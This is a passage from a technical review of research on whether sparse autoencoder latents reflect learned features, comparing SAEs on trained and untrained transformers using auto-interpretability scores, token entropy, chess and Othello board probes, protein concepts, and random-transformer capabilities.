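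The decoder vectors of unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and largely the same region in every run, so unstable latents aren't simply noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs often divide up a shared region differently. In four dimensions, for example, one can replace four perpendicular directions with four others that span the same space, but each new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its best match among the originals. If one run learned the first set and another run learned the second, they would have no latents in common by the 0.7 rule.

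### What low error says about the directions

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on all the activations and one trained on a random fraction of them learn dictionaries that become identical, apart from the order of the latents, as the amount of data grows. This holds if both runs have the same objective, the samples represent the full distribution, training gets close to the lowest possible loss, and every dictionary with that lowest loss contains the same directions. The early disagreement between runs could come from too little training or too little data. The disagreement that remains could mean that the last condition fails because several dictionaries are equally good, or that training keeps stopping at different imperfect solutions.

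A low reconstruction error doesn't distinguish these cases or show whether another run would find the same directions. Agreement between runs is stronger evidence because it shows that training on these activations leads to particular directions rather than others. But as Bricken and colleagues worried, the shared structure may still come from the text rather than from anything the language model learned.

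## Sparse autoencoders trained on untrained transformers

If SAE latents mostly reflect structure in the text, they should look almost as good when the language model is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. SAEs trained on untrained versions of these models came close to SAEs trained on the finished models, both in reconstruction and in how well a language model could describe their latents. However, latents from the deeper layers of trained models tended to respond to a range of tokens, while those from untrained models mostly responded to one token or a few.

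### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues used five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, at every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation has entries, or 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B, and kept 32 of them active per token. The training data was 100 million tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of text.

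They repeated this for five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens in the input to the first layer.

| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
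| Step-0 | Pythia's original random weights, before any training | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Control | Trained | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

Training changes the size of a model's weights as well as their arrangement, so two of the untrained versions copy the scale of the trained weights. Otherwise, an SAE might behave differently on an untrained model only because the activations are larger or smaller. Matching the scale mattered, since the re-randomised models resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 model did, most visibly in the total size of the latent values in larger models. The version with trained embeddings shows whether good scores depend on the information about words in those embeddings.

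The control keeps every trained weight but feeds the model noise. The activations therefore contain no information about the words in the text, and no description based on those words can predict where a latent fires. A high score for the control would have meant that the grading method was broken. A score at chance shows that scoring above chance requires some link between the activations and the text. Untrained models also have such a link, so the control cannot show whether the method detects learning. The three untrained versions test that.

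### Fuzzing scores

For auto-interpretability, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of the latents and was then tested with a method called fuzzing. It received new passages in which special characters marked certain tokens, and had to judge from a latent's description whether the latent fires on the marked tokens.

The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the grader rates a randomly chosen correct passage above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose the grader rates two correct passages 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones 0.7 and 0.2. The correct passage has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5 on average.

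Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE. In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained model and all three untrained versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, gives this model's scores as 0.79 for the trained version, 0.87 to 0.88 for the untrained ones and 0.50 for the control. If these second-hand numbers are right, the untrained versions scored higher than the trained one.

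The result was similar with detection, an easier test in which the grader only has to identify the passages that contain an activating token. It also held on Pythia-160M when Heap and colleagues varied the number of latents from 16 to 128 times the dimension of the activation and when they tried 16 active latents instead of 32. A subset of the experiments used SAEs trained on a billion tokens and gave similar results.

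The gap between trained and untrained models was wider in small models. Untrained versions of Pythia-70M had relatively low scores, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that auto-interpretability separates trained from untrained one-layer transformers. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the SAEs grow with the model, so each latent can be more specific. Pythia-70M's SAEs have 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while Pythia-6.9B's have about five latents per vocabulary token.

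### Reconstruction without behaviour

Explained variance and the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions also followed similar curves for trained and untrained models, and both were often far lower for the control. The control's reconstruction errors tended to grow from layer to layer, while those of the other versions shrank. Heap and colleagues suggest that SAEs do worse on the control because normally distributed noise has the least structure of any distribution with the same mean and variance.

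SAEs with similar explained variance may not have done equally well. Delisle and Tan found that one direction holds most of the variance in the middle layers of trained models, so an SAE can get most of its score there by reconstructing that direction. Random weights seem unlikely to produce such a dominant direction, so an SAE on an untrained model might have to capture more of the activation to get the same score. Measuring the error outside the first principal component, as Delisle and Tan did, would make the comparison fairer.

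Loss recovered cannot be used in the comparison, because an untrained model has no predictive ability. Its loss is high and nearly the same whether the activation is intact, reconstructed or set to zero, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Suppose the loss is 10.84 with the original activation and 10.82 with zeros. A reconstruction with a loss of 10.83 has a loss recovered of 50%, while one with a loss of 10.81, which is slightly better, has −50%.

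The SAEs for the trained models did about as well on loss recovered as SAEs in other papers, so the comparison with untrained models didn't rely on unusually weak SAEs. But the similarity between the trained and untrained results concerns only reconstructions and descriptions. If splicing an SAE into a trained model barely changes the model's predictions, this experiment gives no reason to doubt that the SAE preserves something the model uses.

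### How many tokens a latent responds to

Heap and colleagues expected latents from untrained models to be simpler, even with equal scores. To check, they measured how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. They took the passages used for writing the description, added up the latent's activation on each distinct token $t$, and divided by the total to get a share $p_t$. The entropy of these shares is

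$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

It is zero for a latent that fires on one token only and grows as the activation spreads. Take a latent with a total activation of 16. If all of it falls on "vegetables", the entropy is 0. If 8 falls on "funeral", 4 on "burial" and 4 on "grave", the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, and

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\ln 4 \approx 1.04.$$

An even spread over eight tokens would give $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$.

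Entropy rose with depth in trained models, tended to stay low in untrained models, and was high at every depth in the control. The paper's appendix allows a rough numerical comparison for Pythia-6.9B, as it gives the entropy and fuzzing score of two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers in every version. Each figure in the table is the average of eight latents. Only the differences between the entropies matter, because the scale appears to be compressed: even control latents that fire on a different word in every passage stay below 0.65.

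| Version | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 | Fuzzing score, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing score, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Step-0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Averaged over all layers, the fuzzing score is 0.85 for the trained model's latents and 0.86 for the untrained models' latents. The trained model scores higher in the first half of the network and lower in the second, where its latents spread over more tokens. With eight latents per average, the standard errors are around 0.03 to 0.05, so this crossover is suggestive but not established.

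A latent that always fires on the same word is easy to describe and test, especially when the test is about marked tokens, which may explain why the trained model falls behind. Among the 16 latents from the trained model, entropy and fuzzing score have a correlation of −0.61. Depth could explain some of this correlation, because deeper latents may be harder to describe for other reasons. Still, a score that falls as latents become less tied to single words is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found abstract concepts.

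High entropy alone is no better, since a latent can fire on many tokens either because they share a meaning or because it fires at random. The trained model and the control have the same average entropy in the deeper layers (0.52), but the grader can still predict the trained model's latents much of the time (0.79) and can't predict the control's (0.47). Entropy and the grader's score have to be considered together. Even then, entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, and Heap and colleagues say that it does not measure abstractness directly.

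### What the latents look like

The example latents illustrate the difference. In the trained Pythia-6.9B, one latent at layer 16 fires on street numbers in European addresses, such as the 4 in "Hallenbadweg 4" (entropy 0.414, fuzzing score 0.957). The token "4" also occurs in prices and football scores, so the model has to use the surrounding words to single out addresses. A latent at layer 20 fires on the beginnings of surnames, and its strongest examples are surnames of actresses and film-makers such as Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman (entropy 0.639, fuzzing score 0.900).

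Most of the examples from the untrained models don't need anything like this. One latent at layer 24 fires on "vegetables" and has an entropy of zero and a score of 0.960. Another, at layer 28, fires on the ampersand and has a perfect score. A latent at layer 20 fires on "Stark" in three names that have little in common except that token: "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

Several latents from untrained models respond to words with no apparent connection. The description of one at layer 12 lists "core, literature, meals, and fog", and it scored 0.915. Few people would call that list a concept, but it may well be accurate, and an accurate list lets the grader predict where the latent fires. The trained model has latents of this kind too. One at layer 0 fires on the word fragments "inst" and "intim", according to its description, and scored 0.970.

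A few high scores are harder to explain. One step-0 latent at layer 24 scored 0.923 with a description about past-tense verb forms, but in all five of its published examples it fires on the fragment "Sant", as in "Santorini". It may fire on past-tense verbs in other passages. Or the grader may have used clues in the test itself, such as the same fragment being marked repeatedly, if it was given several passages at once.

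### Why an untrained model has describable latents

The simplest explanation is that each token has its own vector even in an untrained model. An MLP processes each token separately, so it returns the same output for the same input, trained or not. In a transformer without attention, a token would therefore have one activation vector at each layer, wherever it appeared. An SAE with a latent for each token could then reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, and each latent would be easy to describe.

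Attention complicates this by adding information from earlier tokens, but in an untrained model that information may vary little. If a random attention head spreads its attention evenly over many tokens with unrelated vectors, those vectors mostly cancel when averaged. Any part they share survives, but it is nearly the same everywhere, so the SAE's bias can absorb it. The token's own vector therefore remains the largest source of variation. This account fits re-randomised models only roughly, because their weights are as large as a trained model's and they may spread their attention less evenly.

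The results for the five versions fit this explanation well. Fuzzing scores are high for random weights with a fixed vector per token, and at chance for trained weights without fixed vectors. Replacing the trained embeddings with random ones made little difference in Pythia-6.9B, so the vectors don't need to encode what the words mean.

Heap and colleagues frame the question more generally, in terms of sparse structure. Perhaps the inputs to a transformer already consist of sparse sums of features, and random layers preserve this. For a layer that only multiplies by a matrix, one can show that they do. Let the columns of $D$ be feature directions, let $z$ have only a few non-zero entries, and let $\eta$ be noise:

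$$x = Dz + \eta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)\,z + W\eta.$$

The vector $z$ is the same on both sides, so the output is a sum of the same number of features as the input, with the same strengths. Only the directions change, from the columns of $D$ to those of $WD$. If $\eta$ is normal with covariance $\Sigma$, the new noise is normal with covariance $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the same result holds with $I + W$ in place of $W$.

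The new directions must also stay distinguishable for an SAE to recover them, and with random weights they usually do. If the entries of $W$ are independent and normal with mean zero and equal variance, $W$ maps two perpendicular features to unrelated random directions. In Pythia-6.9B's 4,096 dimensions, these typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016.

Token identity gives the first layer's input a sparse structure without any training. Even with random embeddings, each token's input has one active feature out of about 50,000, in a space of 512 to 4,096 dimensions.

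### Toy data and word vectors

The derivation doesn't cover the nonlinear parts of a transformer, and random layers might add sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues explored this with artificial data built from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about 5 present at a time. For comparison, they drew Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. They passed both datasets through a random two-layer MLP and trained ReLU SAEs on its inputs and outputs.

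With enough latents and a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAEs recovered the features in the original data almost perfectly. There is no list of true features for the MLP's outputs, so Heap and colleagues instead measured how much variance an SAE explained at a given sparsity. They took higher explained variance as a sign that the data had more sparse structure.

By that measure, the sparse inputs looked much sparser than the noise, but the difference was much smaller after the MLP. Heap and colleagues conclude that a random MLP's outputs look fairly sparse regardless of its inputs. This supports the idea that random networks add sparse structure. If they only preserved it, the gap between the two datasets should have stayed about as wide.

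The substitute measure is imperfect because an SAE can also explain more variance at a given sparsity when a few directions hold most of the variance, and a random MLP stretches some directions more than others. Comparing the MLP's outputs with noise that has the same covariance could rule this out. The MLP in the experiment also replaces its input, whereas a transformer adds the MLP's output to the original vector in the residual stream.

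Heap and colleagues ran the same test on GloVe word vectors, which are learned from how often words occur together. The gap between these vectors and matching noise was smaller than for the artificial data. Passing either the vectors or the noise through a random MLP again made them easier to reconstruct sparsely. This experiment was smaller and used a single random seed.

The GloVe experiment also tests something different from training an SAE on text. Each of the roughly 400,000 word vectors appears in the GloVe data once, so an SAE can only do well by finding directions that different words share. In running text, common words recur thousands of times, so an SAE can do well by devoting latents to individual words. The low entropies in untrained models suggest that the SAEs there mostly did this, so I think the fixed vector per token explains more of the auto-interpretability result than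 any structure that random layers add. Heap and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

### From the first version to the revision

The first version of the paper appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. It concluded that latents from trained and randomised models were "approximately equally interpretable" as measured by auto-interpretability. The version that Heap and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 has a new title that reflects its narrower claim. It reports similar scores "in many settings" and concludes that a high average score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found features the model learned and uses.

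In the revision, Heap and colleagues thus criticise the metrics more than the method. They write that some latents of SAEs on trained models clearly come from learned computation. They also point out that an untrained network still computes something simple, such as passing on the sparse structure of its inputs, and that an SAE may be describing this correctly. If so, the error lies in treating a good score as evidence of learning.

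In an early reaction on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarised replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers. According to the commenter, they considered the results valid but thought the choice of auto-interpretability pipeline partly explained them. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than the model.

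The step-0 latent with the apparently wrong description shows how this could happen, though one example can't show how often it did. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, points out that when a score depends on a written description, it is hard to separate the interpretability of the latent from the quality of the description and the grading. It proposes tests that don't use a description. These could remove errors introduced by the language model that writes the description, but a latent that fires on "vegetables" every time would presumably still do well.

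Changing the pipeline would therefore solve only part of the problem. Heap and colleagues recommend supplementing the standard scores with routine comparisons with randomised models and measures of how abstract the latents are. The comparisons take little compute for small models. Training and scoring the SAEs for one more version of Pythia-160M took about an hour on a single GPU, compared with about 70 hours for Pythia-6.9B.

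## Where training makes a visible difference

SAEs on trained and untrained Pythia models scored alike largely because a latent that follows a single token is easy to describe. SAEs on trained models do much better when tested against targets that can't be inferred from any single token. The clearest cases are models of board games and protein sequences, where researchers know the right answers in advance. The earliest comparison, on a one-layer language model, gave a more mixed result than later work suggests.

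### A one-layer transformer and its shuffled copy

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. To check how much of the result came from the text, they copied the transformer and shuffled the entries within each weight matrix. The copy has the same weights in random positions, so any difference between the two models comes from how training arranged the weights.

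The SAE for the copy had many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers found no interpretations of these that made much sense.

One of the researchers rated latents from both models, and single neurons from the trained model, on a 14-point scale without knowing which kind he was rating. He gave up to 3 points for his confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the effect on the output fitted it, and 3 for specificity. The median rating was 12 for the trained model's latents and 0 for its neurons. The copy's latents fell into two groups, one at 0 and one higher but still below the trained model's latents.

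Part of this gap comes from the scale itself. In the copy, a latent's effect on the output is random, so even a latent that fires perfectly on one token can score at most 11 points.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, then used written descriptions of the latents to predict how strongly each one fires on each token. The median prediction score was higher for the random copy than for the trained model. The copy had more single-token latents, and they were trivial to predict because they fired on the same token even when only weakly active. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher, while the copy's scored about as well as ordinary neurons.

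Heap and colleagues cite this experiment as one in which auto-interpretability scores separated trained from random transformers. The appendix by Bricken and colleagues contradicts this for the activation score, the one most like Heap and colleagues' own. Human ratings separated the two models, but the automatic score ranked the random transformer above the trained one.

A different automatic test did distinguish the trained model from the random copy. Claude received a description of a latent and 100 tokens, half of which the latent makes much more likely to come next and half of which were random, and judged which were which. Its median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model's latents, 0.53 for neurons and 0.5 (chance) for the random copy.

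The copy could hardly have done better, because its shuffled output weights have no connection with what its latents respond to. The 0.74 is still informative, because an SAE trains only on activations and not on their effect on the output. Any match between the two therefore has to come from the model.

### Chess and Othello

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses facts about a game board in place of written descriptions. The researchers used two eight-layer transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, so they have to compute where the pieces are. For comparison, the researchers trained SAEs on a version with random weights.

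In chess there are 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. The coverage score measures how well the best single latent detects each fact. Its basis is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases on which it fires):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\,\max_{i,\,t}\,F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g).$$

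Here $G$ is the set of facts, and $\phi_{i,t}$ counts latent $i$ as "on" when its value exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum.

Board reconstruction measures how much of the board one can recover from all the latents together. The researchers used 1,000 games to list the facts that each latent indicates with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 new games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever at least one of the latents indicating it fired, then calculated the F1 score of the predicted board.

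The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose three latents each detect a knight on f3 in a different third of the cases where there is one, with no false alarms. The best F1 score for a single latent is then only 0.5, but the three together identify every case correctly.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
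| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best results among many SAEs. The paper's appendix gives lower chess scores for the trained model, 0.41 and 0.67, but the gap is large with either set. The linear probes are classifiers trained with the right answers, and their scores show that the SAEs miss some of what the trained models represent.

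Karvonen and colleagues did not score pieces on their starting squares, because early in a game one can guess most of the board from the position in the text. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, scored 0.01 on reconstruction under this rule and 0.52 without it.

They also measured the board only at the token just before White's move. In the chess transcripts this token is always a full stop, so a latent that responds only to the current token carries no information about the board. In Othello, each token names the square where a player has just placed a disc. This difference may be one reason the random-weight model does somewhat better on Othello.

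### Facts that an untrained model gets right

The chess results for other properties show more precisely what training adds.

| Property of the position | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random weights | Reconstruction, trained | Reconstruction, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player still has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Player may still castle | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
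| Player can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The random-weight model does almost as well as the trained one at identifying whether the player has a queen. Karvonen and colleagues explain that some properties correlate with the move number or with patterns in the notation. For example, most players have a queen early in the game, and castling has its own symbol.

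The near-tie in coverage for "can give check" probably has a different cause. A latent that is always on has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share $p$ of positions with the property, so its F1 score is $2p/(1+p)$. If players could give check in 35% of positions, such a latent would score 0.52 while carrying no information. Reconstruction avoids this problem because it counts only latents with at least 95% precision. The random-weight model's reconstruction score is 0.03.

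Linear probes for piece positions scored 0.26 on the random-weight model and 0.98 on the trained one. Most information about piece positions is therefore not linearly available before training, so no SAE could have recovered the board from the untrained model one latent at a time. The low SAE scores reflect what the untrained model lacks, which a test for learned features should detect.

### Proteins

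Protein language models, which read a protein as a string of amino acids with one token each, offer another test with known answers. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model, and on a version with shuffled weights. They compared the latents with 433 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts mark features such as binding sites.

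A latent counted as a match if its F1 score for some concept was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. A concept can cover hundreds of amino acids, so the researchers calculated precision per amino acid but recall per marked region. A latent therefore did not have to fire throughout a region.

Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept in the trained model, compared with none in the shuffled model, although hundreds of the shuffled model's latents were strongly associated with individual amino acids. If Simon and Zou had tested only for amino acids, they could have concluded that SAEs work well on an untrained model. One might draw a similar conclusion from the auto-interpretability scores for Pythia.

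### Why Pythia gave a different result

Heap and colleagues offer two reasons for the disagreement with their own results, one of which is the small size of the one-layer transformer. In their tests, the gap between trained and untrained Pythia models narrowed as the models grew. But size doesn't explain the activation score, which already favoured the random copy in the smallest model anyone tested.

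The board-game and protein results also come from small models, but the available evidence suggests that size doesn't explain the difference between trained and untrained models. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs on a trained protein model with 3 billion parameters matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, compared with 72 or 95 for a trained model with 8 million parameters. If untrained models still matched almost nothing at the larger size, the gap between trained and untrained models would widen.

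*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a related control on larger language models, although it looks for features in raw activation entries instead of using SAEs. In untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, the search found none of 175 features at its threshold of 0.75. It found 11 in an untrained Mistral 7B, which the paper attributes to similarities between token embeddings that survive random layers. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones. So a suitable test can show a difference between trained and untrained models with billions of parameters.

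Heap and colleagues argue that the board-game data is too unlike language. They write that concepts in language are sparse and that this sparse structure lines up with meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. The point about meaning is persuasive, because the word "vegetables" already stands for a concept, so a latent that merely passes it on looks meaningful. The characters in "Nf3" do not describe the rest of the board.

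The point about sparsity is weaker, because chess concepts can be sparse without appearing in an untrained model. A chessboard holds at most 32 pieces, so at most 32 of the 768 facts about piece positions (about 4%) are true at once. Legal en passant captures are also rare, and the random-weight model scored zero on reconstructing them.

I think the tests differ mainly in how researchers choose the targets. In auto-interpretability they fit a description to each latent, whereas in coverage they choose the facts first and then look for latents that match. Choosing the facts first helps only if the facts require some computation, as the results for queens and amino acids show. Before using a fact as evidence of learning, researchers should check that a linear probe on the untrained model can't already predict it.

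### Tests of causal effect

The output test by Bricken and colleagues suggests another way to detect learning, by changing a latent and checking whether the output changes as the latent's description predicts. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of SAEs on trained and untrained language models using this test in 2025 or 2026, but two papers help show what it would need.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removed single-token latents in six trained language models, using three families of SAEs. Removing one lowered the model's score for the latent's target token, so a latent can be simple and still matter to a trained model. But the same effect could occur without training. Some models use the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output. In such a model, removing the vector for "vegetables" from the residual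 stream should make "vegetables" less likely even if the layers are random. Attributing the effect to training would therefore require an untrained control, and preferably latents that do more than promote their own token.

A latent's total effect on the loss may help to identify such latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that recur between training runs matter more to GPT-2's predictions than those that don't. The word "substring" appeared in 11.3% of their descriptions of recurring latents and 38.9% of their descriptions of the others, while "phrase" appeared in 32.0% and 4.1%. In this trained model, the latents that contribute most tend to be less tied to fragments of words.

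### What random layers can already do

An untrained transformer used as a baseline can still contain useful structure. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings, which represent tokens and their positions at the input, and the output layer, which turns the final activations into predictions.

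With activations of 1,024 entries, these models solved all four algorithmic tasks. The table gives median accuracies over 10 random starts, including those for much narrower models and models in which only the output layer was trained.

| Task | Embeddings and output layer trained | The same, with 16 entries | Output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Finding the value paired with a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 17.7% |
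| Adding 10-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 27.3% |
| Recognising balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

Zhong and Andreas attribute the wide models' success to "subspace selection". Random layers compute different things in different parts of the activation space, and training the embeddings steers the inputs into a small part where the layers happen to compute the right answer. A wide model has more such parts. In the modular addition task, some of the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, as the embeddings of fully trained models do.

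Heap and colleagues point out that their setting is very different, because they never trained embeddings to suit the random layers. An SAE on such a model is closer to the last column of the table, since it receives only what the random layers compute from fixed inputs. On modular addition, training the output layer alone gave 47.9% accuracy on the training examples but only chance accuracy on new ones. The random layers kept the inputs distinct enough for the output layer to memorise some answers, but they didn't provide the sum in a form it could use.

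If training partly works by selecting computations that random layers already perform, SAEs on trained and untrained models may correctly describe some of the same computations. Equal scores for the two SAEs therefore don't show that the latents are meaningless or that the trained model doesn't use them.

Trained and untrained models are less likely to tie when stored knowledge is involved. When Zhong and Andreas had smaller models memorise arbitrary associations between numbers, a fully trained transformer learned 80.5% of them and one with random layers learned 4.5%. A latent that depends on remembered facts should therefore be a better sign of learning than one that responds to a word or a simple pattern. An example is the latent in Pythia-6.9B that responds to the surnames of actresses and film-makers.
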